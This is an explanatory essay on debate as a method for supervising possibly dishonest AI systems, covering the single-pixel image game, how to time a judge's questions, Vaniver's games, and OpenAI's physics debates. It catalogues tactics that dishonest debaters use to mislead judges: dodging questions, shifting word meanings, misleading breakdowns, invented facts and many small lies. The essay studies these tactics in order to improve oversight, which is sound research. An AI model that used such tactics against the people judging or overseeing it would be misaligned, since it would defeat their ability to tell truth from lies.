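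Judges are also likely to act on what they notice. Levine (2018) writes that people everywhere believe liars avoid eye contact and act nervous. The meta-analysis *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) compared people's judgments with 66 kinds of behaviour and found that people strongly associate lying with seeming incompetent (a correlation of 0.59). Someone who runs out of details after five seconds will probably seem incompetent, but so will an honest debater who is shy, tired or speaking a second language, and the judge may then pick the wrong side. Tells can therefore distort the honest debater's win rate in either direction, although the 15-second question should mostly raise it.

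The number of details is harder to classify. *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach* (2021), a meta-analysis of 28 comparisons, found that truth tellers give more details that an interviewer could check (d = 0.49). The theory is that liars deliberately leave such details out because someone might check them. A dishonest debater has the same reason to avoid naming the colour of a particular pixel, and would still have it with an hour to think. If the debater gives only a few details after 15 seconds, the judge cannot tell whether they were being cautious or could not invent more in time.

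Even a contradiction may be partly the result of haste. A dishonest debater who has three seconds to place the dog's tail may put it where the wall should be, and the honest debater will point this out. With a few minutes to plan, the same liar might have put the tail somewhere that contradicted nothing. Catching this mistake is therefore weak evidence that debate can expose a well-chosen lie, even though it looks like a success in the transcript.

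## How to limit the judge's questions

To compensate for the liar's slowness, OpenAI's players limited how fast the judge could ask for information. Irving and colleagues said this was "to make it fair to the liar".

Web searches turn up neither the rate they used nor an experiment comparing different rates, so anyone setting up the game today has to choose a limit and defend it.

### What a fair limit would remove

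A limit on the judge's questions can't be called fair just because it gives both debaters an equal chance of winning, though that is what makes a rule fair in most games. An experimenter could keep slowing the judge down until the dishonest debater won half the games, but the win rate would then be a result of the experimenter's choice and not evidence about debate.

Human liars need extra time to invent details, which AI liars might not need. It is more useful to define a fair limit as one that removes this handicap. Such a limit is fair even if the honest debater still wins 90% of games.

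This definition is hard to apply because quick questions put two kinds of pressure on the dishonest debater. Suppose the judge asks about the dog's ears, tail and collar within a few seconds. The dishonest debater has little time to think, which is the handicap, but must also make three claims that fit together, any of which the honest debater can attack. Irving and colleagues expect honesty to win largely because of this second pressure, so a limit that leaves the dishonest debater with fewer claims to defend weakens what the experiment is meant to test.

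There is also a case for not limiting the judge's questions at all. Nobody supervising a real AI system would slow the judge down to help a dishonest debater. If AI liars, like human ones, need more effort to stay consistent, quick questions would be a legitimate way to catch them, and an experiment that forbids such questions would make debate look weaker than it is.

A limit that is too strict can waste an opportunity by making a good method look bad, but one that is too loose is worse, because it can make a bad method look good and someone might then rely on it. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell write that their main worry is an experiment that approves a method that doesn't work. That risk is a reason to give the liar plenty of time, provided the judge can still ask enough questions.

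### An example with invented timings

These timings are invented, since nobody seems to have measured them in the single-pixel game. Suppose the honest debater needs 3 seconds to find and name a detail in the photograph, while the dishonest debater needs 6 seconds to make one up, plus 2 seconds for each earlier claim to check that the new detail fits. The dishonest debater's first detail then takes 6 seconds, the second 8, and the nth 2n + 4.

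If the judge gives each debater 15 seconds to name as many details as possible, the honest debater names five. The dishonest debater takes 14 seconds to name two and runs out of time on the third.

Now suppose the judge asks one question every 20 seconds. The dishonest debater keeps up for eight answers, because the eighth takes exactly 20 seconds. The ninth takes 22. From then on each late answer also delays the next one, so the liar falls behind quickly:

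| Question | Time the liar needs (seconds) | How late the answer is (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 8 | 20 | 0 |
| 9 | 22 | 2 |
| 10 | 24 | 6 |
| 12 | 28 | 20 |

In this example, a fixed interval only postpones the problem. An interval of T seconds is enough for (T − 4)/2 answers, so 30 seconds is enough for 13 answers and a minute is enough for 28. Twenty questions would require a 44-second interval, and the game would last almost 15 minutes. The honest debater would work for one minute of that time. An interval that starts at 6 seconds and grows by 2 seconds with each question would allow the same twenty answers in 8 minutes and 20 seconds.

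Neither schedule hides how long each debater takes to answer. The honest debater answers the eighth question in 3 seconds and the dishonest debater takes 20, so a judge who sees both answers arrive can tell from the delay who is dishonest, without a ninth question.

Real players would not follow this formula. A liar who describes their own dog from memory might hardly slow down, since the details of a real dog already fit together. A nervous liar might fall behind on the third question. This variation makes it risky to copy an interval from another group's game without testing it first.

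### What each kind of limit costs

An experimenter can remove the liar's handicap by giving the liar more time to invent answers or by hiding from the judge how long the liar took. Most of the available rules do only one of these.

| Rule | Does the liar get more time to invent? | Does it hide the delay? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum interval between questions | Yes, until the story gets too long | No | Longer games, or fewer questions |
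| Cap on the number of questions | No | No | Fewer claims for the honest debater to attack |
| Preparation time | Yes, for questions the liar expects | Partly | Several extra minutes per game |
| Releasing both answers together | Only if the deadline is generous | Yes | Everyone waits for the slower debater |
| Showing finished transcripts to fresh judges | No | Mostly | The new judges cannot ask anything |

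The cap is the weakest of these rules. In the invented example, the judge could ask eight questions in quick succession, and the honest debater would need 24 seconds to answer them, while the dishonest debater would need 104. The cap would not have helped the dishonest debater answer faster, but it would have kept the false story short and easy to defend.

A cap also makes evasion more effective. *Writeup*, a progress report on informal debates, describes dishonest debaters who often avoided precise answers and steered the conversation away from the weak parts of their argument. A judge with only eight questions may not want to use two of them on the same point. If an experimenter uses a cap, repeating a question that a debater dodged should not count towards it.

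Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used a gentler way to keep debates short in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. In their experiment at New York University, debaters argued about a short story that the judge could not read. The judge could continue for as many rounds as they liked, but each extra round slightly lowered their score. The score was log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. For a judge at 80%, another round improves the score if it raises that probability to at least about 83%. Without some penalty for length, the debaters could eventually have quoted the entire story.

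Even with this freedom, judges often stopped too soon. In 33% of the debates they got wrong, judges ended the session after one round or immediately after changing their mind, so neither debater could answer the judge's final reasoning. A hard cap could force the same early ending on judges who would have continued.

Preparation time works better, but only for the questions that the liar expects. With the invented timings, planning ten details of a fake dog takes two and a half minutes. If the liar can recall each one in 3 seconds, the answers come as fast as the honest debater's. An unplanned eleventh detail takes 26 seconds, and a judge who knows about the preparation may try to ask for one. Giving the liar a real photograph of the other animal would leave fewer gaps, but someone would have to find a suitable one for every game.

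Michael and colleagues noticed that the dishonest debater often took longer to write, so their software showed the judge the debaters' latest statements only after both had submitted them. The judge therefore could not tell which debater had caused a long wait. The debaters also wrote their opening statements at the same time, without seeing each other's, so the dishonest debater could not build an opening around the honest one's.

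Revealing both answers at the same time requires typed answers, because a judge in the same room would see who was still thinking. It also doesn't give the dishonest debater any more time. If both answers appear after ten seconds, the honest debater may have written three details and the dishonest debater half of one. In Michael and colleagues' debates, players could log in and take their turn whenever they liked, although the researchers also set aside hours each week for debates closer to real time. Letting players choose when to respond removes most of the time pressure but can make a debate much slower than a game in one room.

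Showing the finished transcript to new judges hides the debaters' faces, voices and pauses, and lets one debate produce many verdicts. Irving and Askell used this method but warned that some tells might remain. For instance, the transcript still contains the first judge's questions. If that judge asked a harder question because a debater hesitated, the new judges see the question and perhaps a bad answer to it, so a pause they never saw may lead them to rule against the dishonest debater.

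The single-pixel game probably works best if the debaters type their answers, the software releases both together after a fixed time that is long enough for most liars to write an answer, and the game runs long enough for the judge to ask as many questions as before. This makes games longer, since twenty questions at one a minute take twenty minutes.

### When the judge asks too little

OpenAI's researchers learned about the opposite danger from two debates on theoretical computer science. In each, experts argued in front of a layperson, and one expert had to lie.

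The first was about whether two classes of problems, P and BPP, are probably equal. P contains the problems that a computer can solve reasonably quickly. BPP contains those it can solve reasonably quickly if it may flip coins and occasionally give a wrong answer. So the question is roughly whether coin flips let a computer solve more problems quickly. The debaters could point to a short piece of a definition on Wikipedia, but not to any page that answered the question.

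To reduce tells, the debaters wrote the transcript with very little input from the layperson in the room, and the researchers then showed it to several other people. The plan failed because even the layperson in the room picked the liar. According to Irving and Askell, this person had misunderstood the question. The honest debater could easily have corrected the misunderstanding, but never learned what the layperson was thinking.

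In the second debate, the researchers let the judge comment and ask questions throughout. The topic was how fast a quantum computer can solve satisfiability problems. Solving one means deciding whether any setting of the N inputs to a circuit of "and", "or" and "not" gates makes the output true.

The honest debater, called Blue, said that this very probably takes at least about 2^(cN) steps, where c is a constant below 1/2 and probably above 1/10. The dishonest debater, Red, said that about N² steps were enough, thanks to Shor's algorithm, which exists but is for factoring numbers. With 100 inputs, Red's answer gives about 10,000 steps, while Blue's gives at least about a trillion if c is 0.4.

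The judge often asked for explanations, such as what a satisfiability problem was, what the two formulas meant and what the letter O in Blue's answer stood for. Later, Red described a supposed algorithm and gave some figures for how it would progress. The judge asked Blue whether Red would be right about the whole question if this calculation worked. Blue said yes, which narrowed the debate about quantum computing to that one calculation.

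Neither expert had the calculation ready, and Blue admitted needing to work through it before saying exactly where Red had gone wrong. When the judge asked to see the results, the judge was told this would need an adjournment, and the group decided to continue without one. Time pressure mostly hurts the liar in the single-pixel game, but it can also hurt the honest side in a debate between experts, which is another reason to allow plenty of time.

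Blue eventually won the point with a rule from quantum mechanics. Each possible state of a quantum computer has an amplitude, and the squared sizes of the amplitudes are probabilities, so they have to add up to 1. Red's algorithm broke this rule by taking some amplitude away from one state and adding the same amount to another. For example, amplitudes of 0.8 and 0.6 have squares of 0.64 and 0.36, which add up to 1. Moving 0.1 from the first to the second gives 0.7 and 0.7, whose squares add up to 0.98.

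Each debater could quote one sentence from Wikipedia, and Blue used its quote to show the judge that this rule was real. Red replied that a measurement after each step would fix the total. Blue answered that the contradiction came before the measurement, and the debate then reached its 3,000-word limit. The judge correctly picked Blue, as did everyone who later read the transcript, a task meant to take at most 15 to 20 minutes.

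Two debates on different questions cannot show how much the judge's questions helped, and Irving and Askell say that the transcript is only an illustration. The later readers were also not fully independent, because they could see the first judge's reactions, including a remark to Red that one argument seemed weak. But the first debate does show how the liar can win when the judge says too little, and that guarding against tells does not prevent this.

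The debates also suggest that the limit should apply only to questions that force a debater to invent new details. A question such as "What does O mean?" does not force the liar to invent anything, so there is little reason to restrict it. Likewise, the judge in the single-pixel game should be free to ask which rectangle a debater means, and should wait only before asking for new details. The boundary is not always clear. Blue's request that Red write down the exact matrix for the algorithm clarified Red's claim but also forced Red to make something up.

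Judges can also reveal a misunderstanding without asking anything. In Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge reported a probability for each answer every round, and both debaters could see these probabilities. An honest debater who sees the judge assign 80% to the wrong answer knows that something has gone wrong, but may not know what.

### Whether Blue's answer is still the honest one

Irving and Askell noted at the time that nobody had proved an answer to the satisfiability question. Both experts believed Blue's answer, but part of the basis for that belief disappeared in October 2026.

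Many computer scientists had accepted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above zero. 3-SAT asks whether a list of conditions, each involving three variables, can all be satisfied at once. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis, and so did Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the exponent in OpenAI's algorithm is proportional to n log log n / √(log n), which eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n. The algorithm works for conditions of any fixed maximum length, and a quantum computer can run it too, so Blue's lower bound is false for problems of this kind.

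But the debaters had defined satisfiability for circuits with N inputs, and Blue's estimate ignored the number of gates. Using the new algorithms on a circuit requires first translating it into a list of short conditions, which adds variables. The translation in *Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting* (Wu and Wang, 2026) adds at least one variable for every gate, and can add three for a gate with many inputs. A circuit with 100 inputs and 1,000 gates therefore becomes a problem with at least 1,100 variables. The new method would have to shrink the exponent by a factor of 11 just to match a search through all 2^100 inputs. It has an advantage only when the number of gates grows at most slightly faster than the number of inputs.

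Nobody, then, has refuted Blue's answer for general circuits. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) point out in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that a related hypothesis, that no algorithm can do substantially better than 2^n, is still open even for lists of conditions of unlimited length. These lists are a special kind of circuit, so an ordinary algorithm that broke Blue's bound for all circuits would have settled that hypothesis too.

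Red's answer is no more plausible than before. The new exponent is only slightly smaller than n, so the running time is still nowhere near N² steps, and the new algorithms have nothing to do with Shor's. They also make no practical difference. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. But one of Blue's supporting claims needs an update. Blue said that most experts saw no method significantly faster than checking all the assignments, and a faster one now exists for 3-SAT, at least in theory. Meichanetzidis, Laakkonen and colleagues (2026) add in *Implications of Sub-Exponential Counting for Quantum Advantage* that it is also faster than the quantum method that had been the fastest known for 3-SAT.

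The judges were therefore right to choose Blue, and would still be right today. An experimenter reusing the question should state that it is about circuits with any number of gates. Otherwise a well-informed dishonest debater could truthfully cite the refutation and leave out the part about gates.

### An experiment that would measure the effect

To learn what a question limit does, an experimenter would have to vary the pace of the questions but not their number. In every game, the judge could ask twelve questions about the picture, and the software would release both typed answers together. The answers would appear after 10 seconds in the fast games and after a minute in the slow ones. Judges could ask at any time what a statement meant.

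That comparison alone would not reveal why the liar did better in the slow games. The extra minute might have removed a handicap, or it might have removed legitimate pressure. To separate the two, half of the dishonest debaters in each group would get a real photograph of the other animal to describe, so that they had little to invent. The win rates below are made up to show how an experimenter would read the result:

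| Dishonest debater | Honest debater's win rate, fast games | Honest debater's win rate, slow games |
|---|---|---|
| Has to invent a picture | 90% | 70% |
| Has a real picture to describe | 75% | 70% |

Here, when the questions are slowed, the honest debater loses 20 percentage points against liars who have to invent a picture, but only 5 against liars who already have one. The 15-point difference comes from the effort of invention, which a fair limit should remove. The other 5 points come from pressure that affects even liars who already have a picture, such as having to decide quickly which true details are safe to mention. If the honest debater lost 20 points against both kinds of liar, the limit would mostly be removing something other than the effort of invention.

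A second comparison would keep the slow pace and let the judge ask four, twelve or twenty-four questions. If the honest debater won more often with more questions, even though the liar had a full minute for each answer, this would suggest that having to stay consistent across answers was exposing the lies. A cap on questions would then deprive the judge of evidence they need.

The first comparison would require almost 1,000 games. With the win rates in the table, an experimenter would need about 240 games in each of the four conditions for an 80% chance of detecting the 15-point difference at the usual 5% significance level. Fresh judges could read the transcripts and add more verdicts, but several verdicts on one game provide less information than the same number of separate games.

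A smaller pilot could at least help choose the interval. The experimenter would start with quick questions and lengthen the interval from one set of games to the next until the honest debater's win rate stopped falling. More time would then no longer help these particular liars, but it might help more practised ones, so the experimenter would have to repeat the pilot as the players improved.

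## Disputes that one revealed pixel cannot settle

Given enough time, a dishonest debater can also choose lies that no single pixel would disprove. Shah (2018), in *The Alignment Newsletter #6*, highlighted an account of several such games by a player who writes as Vaniver. Vaniver ended up more optimistic about debate, but worried that its success might depend on the examples being toy problems.

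Vaniver's cases show that the argument about unspent pixels, in which an unchallenged claim counts as true, relies on four assumptions:

- The claim is sharp enough for one pixel to contradict it.
- The judge can read the revealed pixel.
- The debaters agree on what the pixel would mean.
- Both debaters know the right answer.

### Whiskers and shades of grey

Vaniver considered whiskers fairly strong evidence for a cat but found them basically impossible to prove with one pixel. A whisker is a thin light line across darker fur, and any light pixel on it could also be white fur or light reflecting off dark fur. Rectangles don't help much, because it takes many small ones to trace a thin diagonal line. A dishonest debater can deny that there are whiskers without making a sharp claim about any pixel.

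Debates about hidden texts have a similar problem. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), people judged debates in which the debaters could quote from a text. In 26% of the debates that the judges got wrong, the correct answer was hard to show with quotes.

Vaniver found only one reliably useful feature, the shape of the pupils. In bright light a cat's pupil is a vertical slit, while a dog's is round. If the honest debater draws a tall, narrow rectangle around the pupil and the dishonest debater draws a square, some pixels lie inside the square but outside the rectangle. One debater has to say such a pixel is dark and the other that it is the colour of the iris, so revealing it exposes the lie. But a cat's pupils become round in dim light, and then this method fails too.

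A dishonest debater can get away with small lies about colour. Suppose a pixel is light grey and the dishonest debater calls it medium grey. If the honest debater reveals it, the judge sees a grey square with nothing to compare it with, and may not think that anyone has lied. The honest debater would then have no reveal left to expose a worse lie, such as calling a white pixel black. The dishonest debater can therefore tell many small lies, none of which is worth using the reveal on.

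In Vaniver's extreme version of this idea, a dishonest debater could look for an altered picture x′ that a judge would take for the other animal, while keeping its largest difference from the hidden photograph x, max |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|, as small as possible. Researchers call such pictures adversarial examples and use them to fool image classifiers. If the largest difference is 8, on a scale from 0 for black to 255 for white, the debaters never disagree by more than 8 about any pixel, although one is describing a cat and the other a dog. This would be a serious problem if the judge were a program, but it matters less with human judges, because a cat photograph changed this slightly usually still looks like a cat to a person.

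### A pupil that was too light

In one of Vaniver's games, a debater revealed a pixel and said that it was part of a pupil. Its colour was about #404040, or 64 out of 255 for each of red, green and blue. We would expect a pupil to be somewhat darker, but this is only weak evidence of a lie. The other debater then revealed a neighbouring pixel from the true pupil, which was about #080808, or 8 out of 255.

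The first debater lied about what the pixel belonged to, not about its colour. The judge could not tell this from a dark grey square alone, and needed the darker pixel to see how dark a pupil was in this photograph.

The honest debater could show this contrast only because the opponent had already revealed the grey pixel. A more careful liar would have made the same claim without revealing a pixel. The honest debater could then have shown the judge the grey pixel or the nearly black one, but not both.

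### When both debaters agree on the pixels

Cats and dogs have differently proportioned faces, so a judge can often tell them apart by asking both debaters to draw rectangles around the eyes and nose. Vaniver thought the dishonest debater had basically lost once the honest one had located these features, but a photograph of a dark cat made him less sure. The dishonest debater could claim that a spot on the cat's chest was the nose of a chocolate Labrador, and the honest debater would reply that it was chest fur. Both would agree that the spot was dark, so revealing a pixel there wouldn't help the judge decide between them.

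In the game about the green eye, the honest debater solved a similar problem by finding a place where an eye and a blade of grass would have different colours. On a uniformly dark animal, there may be no pixel near the nose whose colour would settle the dispute. The honest debater can switch to the pupils, but the liar can also switch. Vaniver imagined a liar who makes five arguments for a dog. The honest debater can disprove perhaps one of them, and only by using up the reveal.

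Irving and colleagues want one disproved argument to be enough to lose the debate, but that helps only if the honest debater can disprove one of the opponent's arguments. Here the judge has two explanations of the same dark patch, and the debaters don't agree on any observation that would show which explanation is right.

The same thing can happen in debates about more serious subjects. In Vaniver's example, one debater says a drug will lengthen life by clearing out aged cells, while the other says the sudden increase in dead cells will shorten life. They could agree on every measurement and still disagree about what the measurements imply. To decide, the judge may need to know as much about the subject as the debaters do.

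More practice at judging may not solve this. In *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, a computer judge sees 4 of an image's 36 cells, and some false claims can score higher than the truth even after the judge learns the best policy its training can reach.

### Invented facts about animals

In another game, Vaniver was the honest debater and the photograph showed a tortoiseshell cat, whose coat is a patchwork of colours. He described where each colour was and argued that dogs can't have this coat. Brindle, a streaked pattern that some dogs have, is different. He then realised that he could have invented a similar fact and stated it just as confidently. A judge who knew little about coats could not have told the true fact from an invented one, and no pixel in the photograph shows which coats dogs can have.

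The missing assumption is again that the debaters agree on an inference, but this time they disagree about animals in general rather than about the photograph. An opponent who knows that a claim about breeds is false can say so, but the judge then has only one debater's word against the other's.

A reader raised a related problem in a discussion with Irving and colleagues. If two suppliers debate in front of a customer and one says that its product is made of baby unicorns, the other probably cannot refute this, because it has never seen how its rival makes the product. Both debaters in the single-pixel game see the whole photograph, so neither has private facts about it. But a debater who has bred dogs for twenty years may know things about dogs that the opponent cannot confirm or deny.

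Judges can sometimes follow an argument without understanding its terms. Irving and colleagues give an example from category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, in which the judge only has to check whether a conclusion follows from statements that both debaters accept. Similarly, if both debaters accept that no dog is tortoiseshell and that the animal in question is, the judge can rule out a dog without knowing what "tortoiseshell" means. A dishonest debater can prevent this by claiming that some dogs are tortoiseshell, which carries no risk if the judge has no way to look it up.

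### A drawing that could be either animal

In a game that Vaniver did not watch, one group in his office used a drawing that one debater sincerely thought showed a cat and the other sincerely thought showed a dog. Through a misunderstanding, both also believed they were the liar, so each argued for the animal they did not see.

The drawing had huge, round pupils, which suggested a dog, and a pink, triangular nose and pointed ears, which suggested a cat. The fur looked more like a dog's, but it might have been wet. The debaters would have agreed on every pixel of the ears, but they disagreed about how much pointed ears should count.

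Some invented numbers show why a reveal cannot settle this. Suppose the nose is twice as likely in a drawing of a cat as in one of a dog, and the ears are three times as likely. The round pupils are half as likely in a cat, and the fur is a third as likely. If the two animals were equally likely to begin with and the clues are independent, the odds of a cat are

2 × 3 × ½ × ⅓ = 1,

so the clues cancel out. A debater who persuades the judge that the ears should count six times instead of three has doubled the odds to two to one. The judge can check the multiplication, but no pixel shows that six is wrong.

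In this case, the assumption that both debaters know the answer is false. They would have disagreed even if each had argued for what they believed, so there would have been no liar for the judge to identify.

A debater who does know the answer can also exploit ambiguity. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* examined 12 debates on general-knowledge questions in which an AI judge had chosen the wrong side. In six, the question was ambiguous, and the dishonest debater had interpreted it in a way that supported the false answer. In another, the judge would have needed verified outside information to decide. The sample included only mistakes, so these figures do not show how often ambiguity leads to one.

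### How well the proposed fixes work

One commenter replied to Vaniver that debaters should give exact values for red, green and blue. The commenter argued that an AI debater has no legitimate reason to offer a subjective impression, so the judge can rule against any debater who does. For disputed facts about the world, the honest debater could point the judge to a textbook. The commenter admitted that this would not always be possible and did not know what to do when it wasn't.

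| Case | Exact colour values | Ruling against vague impressions | A trusted source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whiskers | Help, but take a long time | Could hurt the honest debater | Could say how the whiskers of cats and dogs differ |
| Pupil that was too light | Help | Little effect, because the colour was true | Little effect |
| Many small lies | Help | Helps | No effect |
| Nose or chest fur | Little effect if both are equally dark | Little effect | Could show the proportions of a dog's face |
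| Invented facts about breeds | No effect | No effect | Helps if it covers the fact |
| Ambiguous drawing | No effect | No effect | Little effect |

The honest debater can use exact pixel values to prove that there is a thin light line where a whisker should be. They read out the brightness of five neighbouring pixels, say 60, 62, 205, 61 and 58, and then do the same for rows further along. If the bright pixel moves steadily sideways from row to row, the line is there. The liar has to accept all the numbers or deny one that the honest debater can reveal. Reading out ten rows of five numbers takes 50 seconds at one number per second, and this covers only one whisker. The liar can still say that the line is a piece of straw.

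Stating exact pixel values also resolves the dispute about the pupil. The honest debater can say that one pixel is 64 and its neighbour is 8, and the liar must then either admit the contrast or deny a value that revealing the pixel would confirm.

People cannot read exact pixel values off a photograph by eye, so human debaters would need software that displays them. Without it, the judge would have to forgive honest errors, which would also allow small lies. If the judge forgives errors of up to 20, a liar can overstate the darker of two neighbouring pixels by 20 and understate the brighter one by 20, which hides any contrast of up to 40. The contrast of 56 in the pupil would only shrink to 16.

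Vaniver objected to banning impressions because they save time. A word such as "ear" replaces a long list of numbers, and in real uses of debate the judge's time is valuable. Banning every impression would also prevent the honest debater from saying what the numbers represent together. It seems better to allow such words but require a debater to support them with colours or positions when the opponent asks.

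For the ambiguous drawing, the commenter suggested that debaters give probabilities instead of definite answers. Irving and colleagues similarly propose that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater was overconfident about it. In discussion with them, a reader objected that this puts answers with many weak clues at a disadvantage, because even a well-calibrated debater is overconfident about some clues and the opponent can look for the worst one.

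This disadvantage grows with the number of clues. Suppose the honest debater's errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The expected error on a single clue is zero, but the largest overstatement among ten clues will average about 15 points. An opponent who finds that overstatement can accuse the honest debater of exaggerating. One of the debate paper's authors replied that he was relatively optimistic that some mechanism could fix this.

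Irving and colleagues also suggest that the judge reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified. This would suit the drawing, since the best answer may be that it could show either animal. But debaters with assigned sides cannot give this answer, so the experimenter should ask several people to classify each picture beforehand and discard any they disagree about. This makes the results easier to interpret, but it excludes questions that even experts are unsure about, which is where Vaniver thought debate would be most useful.

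### When knowledge of animals decides the game

Vaniver believed that knowing a lot about cats and dogs gave him a significant edge. In one game he judged, both debaters agreed on the animal's colouring, which he knew only dogs have. The debater arguing for a cat apparently didn't know this. The verdict would have been correct, but mostly because of what the judge already knew.

A simple way to spot such games is to have the judge write down which statement decided the verdict. The opponent can use a pixel to contest "There is brick where the head should be", which is about the photograph, but not "No dog has this coat", which is about dogs in general. If many verdicts depend on statements like the second, the honest debater's win rate partly measures who knows more about animals, or who sounds as if they do.

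Switching roles helps separate honesty from knowledge. The same two people play twice, with different photographs and judges, and the one who lied in the first game is honest in the second. If the honest side wins both games, this is some evidence that honesty has an advantage. If the same person wins both, knowledge or skill probably mattered more. One pair of games could go either way by chance, so the experimenter needs many pairs.

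The experimenter can correct for unequal knowledge by matching debaters on their scores in a short quiz about breeds, or by giving both the same page of facts. A more thorough method would use pictures of two invented animals and give all three players a list of the animals' features. Nobody would then know anything about the animals beyond what is on the list, but the debaters could still argue about which features the picture shows.

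A judge who knows too little about animals may show different signs, such as asking whether a fact about them is true or switching sides every time a debater states a new one. Irving and colleagues suggest asking for the judge's opinion after different statements, and they consider debate to be failing if each new statement still changes that opinion at the end. An experimenter can also show the same transcript to people who know a lot about animals and to people who don't. If the first group picks the honest debater 90% of the time and the second only 60%, ignorance probably accounts for much of the difference.

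A field guide that both debaters can quote would correct for some of this, as the Wikipedia quote did in the debate about quantum computing. Irving and colleagues also suggest a majority vote of several judges, but this works only if the judges make different mistakes. Three independent judges who are each right 70% of the time reach the correct majority verdict 78% of the time. If all three believe the same invented fact about spaniels, the vote doesn't help.

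Some honest debaters will lose even though a good pixel was available. Michael and colleagues found that in 46% of the debates their judges got wrong, the honest debater could have made better use of the evidence in the story. After a loss in the single-pixel game, the experimenter can show the photograph and transcript to another skilled player and ask for a pixel that would have exposed the lie. If that player finds one, the honest debater needed more practice. If several good players find none, the photograph may be like the one of the dark cat, and the experimenter should count such games separately.

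## Running debates on physics questions

In the single-pixel game, the debaters can see something that the judge cannot. In 2019, Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano, Long Ouyang and Geoffrey Irving at OpenAI tried a different information gap. People who knew physics well debated questions from the book *Thinking Physics* in front of judges who could read the whole question but did not understand the subject.

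The team's report, *Writeup*, compares the supervision problem to a layperson hiring a physicist and paying based on how good the answers look. The physicist then has little reason to work hard or even to be right.

### A question about a melting ice cube

One of the team's questions was about an ice cube with a large air bubble inside, floating in water. When the ice melts, does the water level rise, fall or stay the same?

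The water level stays the same. Suppose the ice weighs 92 grams and takes up 100 cm³, and the bubble adds another 20 cm³. A floating object pushes aside its own weight in water, and 92 grams of water takes up 92 cm³. So 92 cm³ of the cube is below the surface and 28 cm³ is above it. When the ice melts, it becomes 92 cm³ of water, which exactly fills the space that the cube took up below the surface. The air escapes and makes practically no difference.

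The team looked for questions like this one, which attentive judges often got wrong but debaters reliably got right. The answer had to depend on several steps of reasoning, with little mathematics and no single decisive argument. It also had to follow from understanding the physics, not just from observation. A question about slinkies failed this test because videos clearly show what a slinky does, but the team could not find a convincing explanation of why. Other questions turned out to be ambiguous when the team, while preparing the dishonest side, noticed a reasonable case for a different answer.

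At first, the researchers planned to show transcripts to many online workers. They would compare judge accuracy with the workers' accuracy before reading anything, and after reading a single explanation that might be right or wrong. But the workers rushed, so the researchers switched to better judges who could talk with the debaters. They also set a simpler target, that judges should pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after at most 10 minutes of reading and deciding. They reasoned that if honesty has a systematic advantage, it should win almost every time, and that they could check this faster than a small improvement over a baseline.

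### How the dishonest debaters escaped

In the early debates, the two sides took turns writing whatever they liked, up to 350 characters at a time. Even smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate did not reliably find the right answer.

Dishonest debaters often dodged questions. In one debate about ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the iceberg's density varied from one part to another. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand, asked what "varying" meant, and then asked a question of their own. The judge had trouble keeping track of which questions were still open, and the debaters mostly repeated their best arguments in slightly different words.

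The dishonest debater could also win by breaking the problem down in a misleading way, then making claims that were each true but together supported the wrong answer. An honest debater who spent the whole debate attacking this breakdown did worse than one who built their own argument.

A third tactic was to change what a word meant. In a question about an iceberg with an air bubble, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases and the water spills over the edge of the tub. Displacement is the volume of water that an object pushes aside. The ice cube from before, with its bubble entirely below the surface, shows what is wrong with this argument. When the air escapes, water fills the hole and the ice sinks:

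| Volume below the surface | Before the air escapes | After the air escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Ice | 72 cm³ | 92 cm³ |
| Air | 20 cm³ | 0 cm³ |
| Total | 92 cm³ | 92 cm³ |

The dishonest debater switched between two meanings of "its displacement". When the honest debater questioned the increase, the dishonest debater meant the displacement of the ice alone, which does increase but does not make the water spill. When the honest debater questioned the spill, the dishonest debater meant the displacement of the ice and air together, which would make the water spill if it increased, but it does not increase.

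The honest debater could point out the switch, but the judge often didn't follow the explanation. The judge also couldn't just rule against anyone who was ambiguous, because with so little space the honest debater was bound to say ambiguous things too.

### The revised rules

The team redesigned the debate so that each round covers a narrower disagreement than the last. A debate starts with one player defending a claim and the other objecting to it, and then runs as follows:

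1. Both debaters write an argument at the same time. It consists of two to four claims, and the whole argument, including the statement it supports, has to fit into 250 characters.
2. Both then write objections to the other's argument, again at the same time and within 250 characters in total. They can object to a single claim or to the way the claims fit together.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges every objection. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument. By challenging one, a debater stakes the whole debate on that objection being wrong.
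4. If there are challenged objections, one of them becomes the subject of the next round. To make the test harder, the team let the dishonest debater choose which one.
5. The rounds continue until nobody challenges an objection or the debate reaches a fixed number of rounds.
6. The judge decides who won the last round, using the earlier ones only for context. That player wins the whole debate.

Because the players write at the same time, neither gains an advantage from going first or last. Both also have to build an argument and attack one, so neither can spend the whole debate attacking.

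*Writeup* illustrates the rounds with a small version of the prime-counting debate. The dishonest debater says there are nine primes up to 20, and the honest debater says there are eight. In the next round, they argue over whether five or four of these are at most 10. In the last round, the dishonest debater claims that two primes lie "between 5 and 10" and the honest debater says there is only one, so the judge only has to settle that disagreement.

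As in the single-pixel game, the judge should treat one clear lie as decisive and accept anything that both debaters agree on. The researchers were less sure what a judge should conclude when a debater concedes an objection. A dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning has nothing to lose by trying any objection that works more than 10% of the time, so objections may be poor evidence of where the real flaws are.

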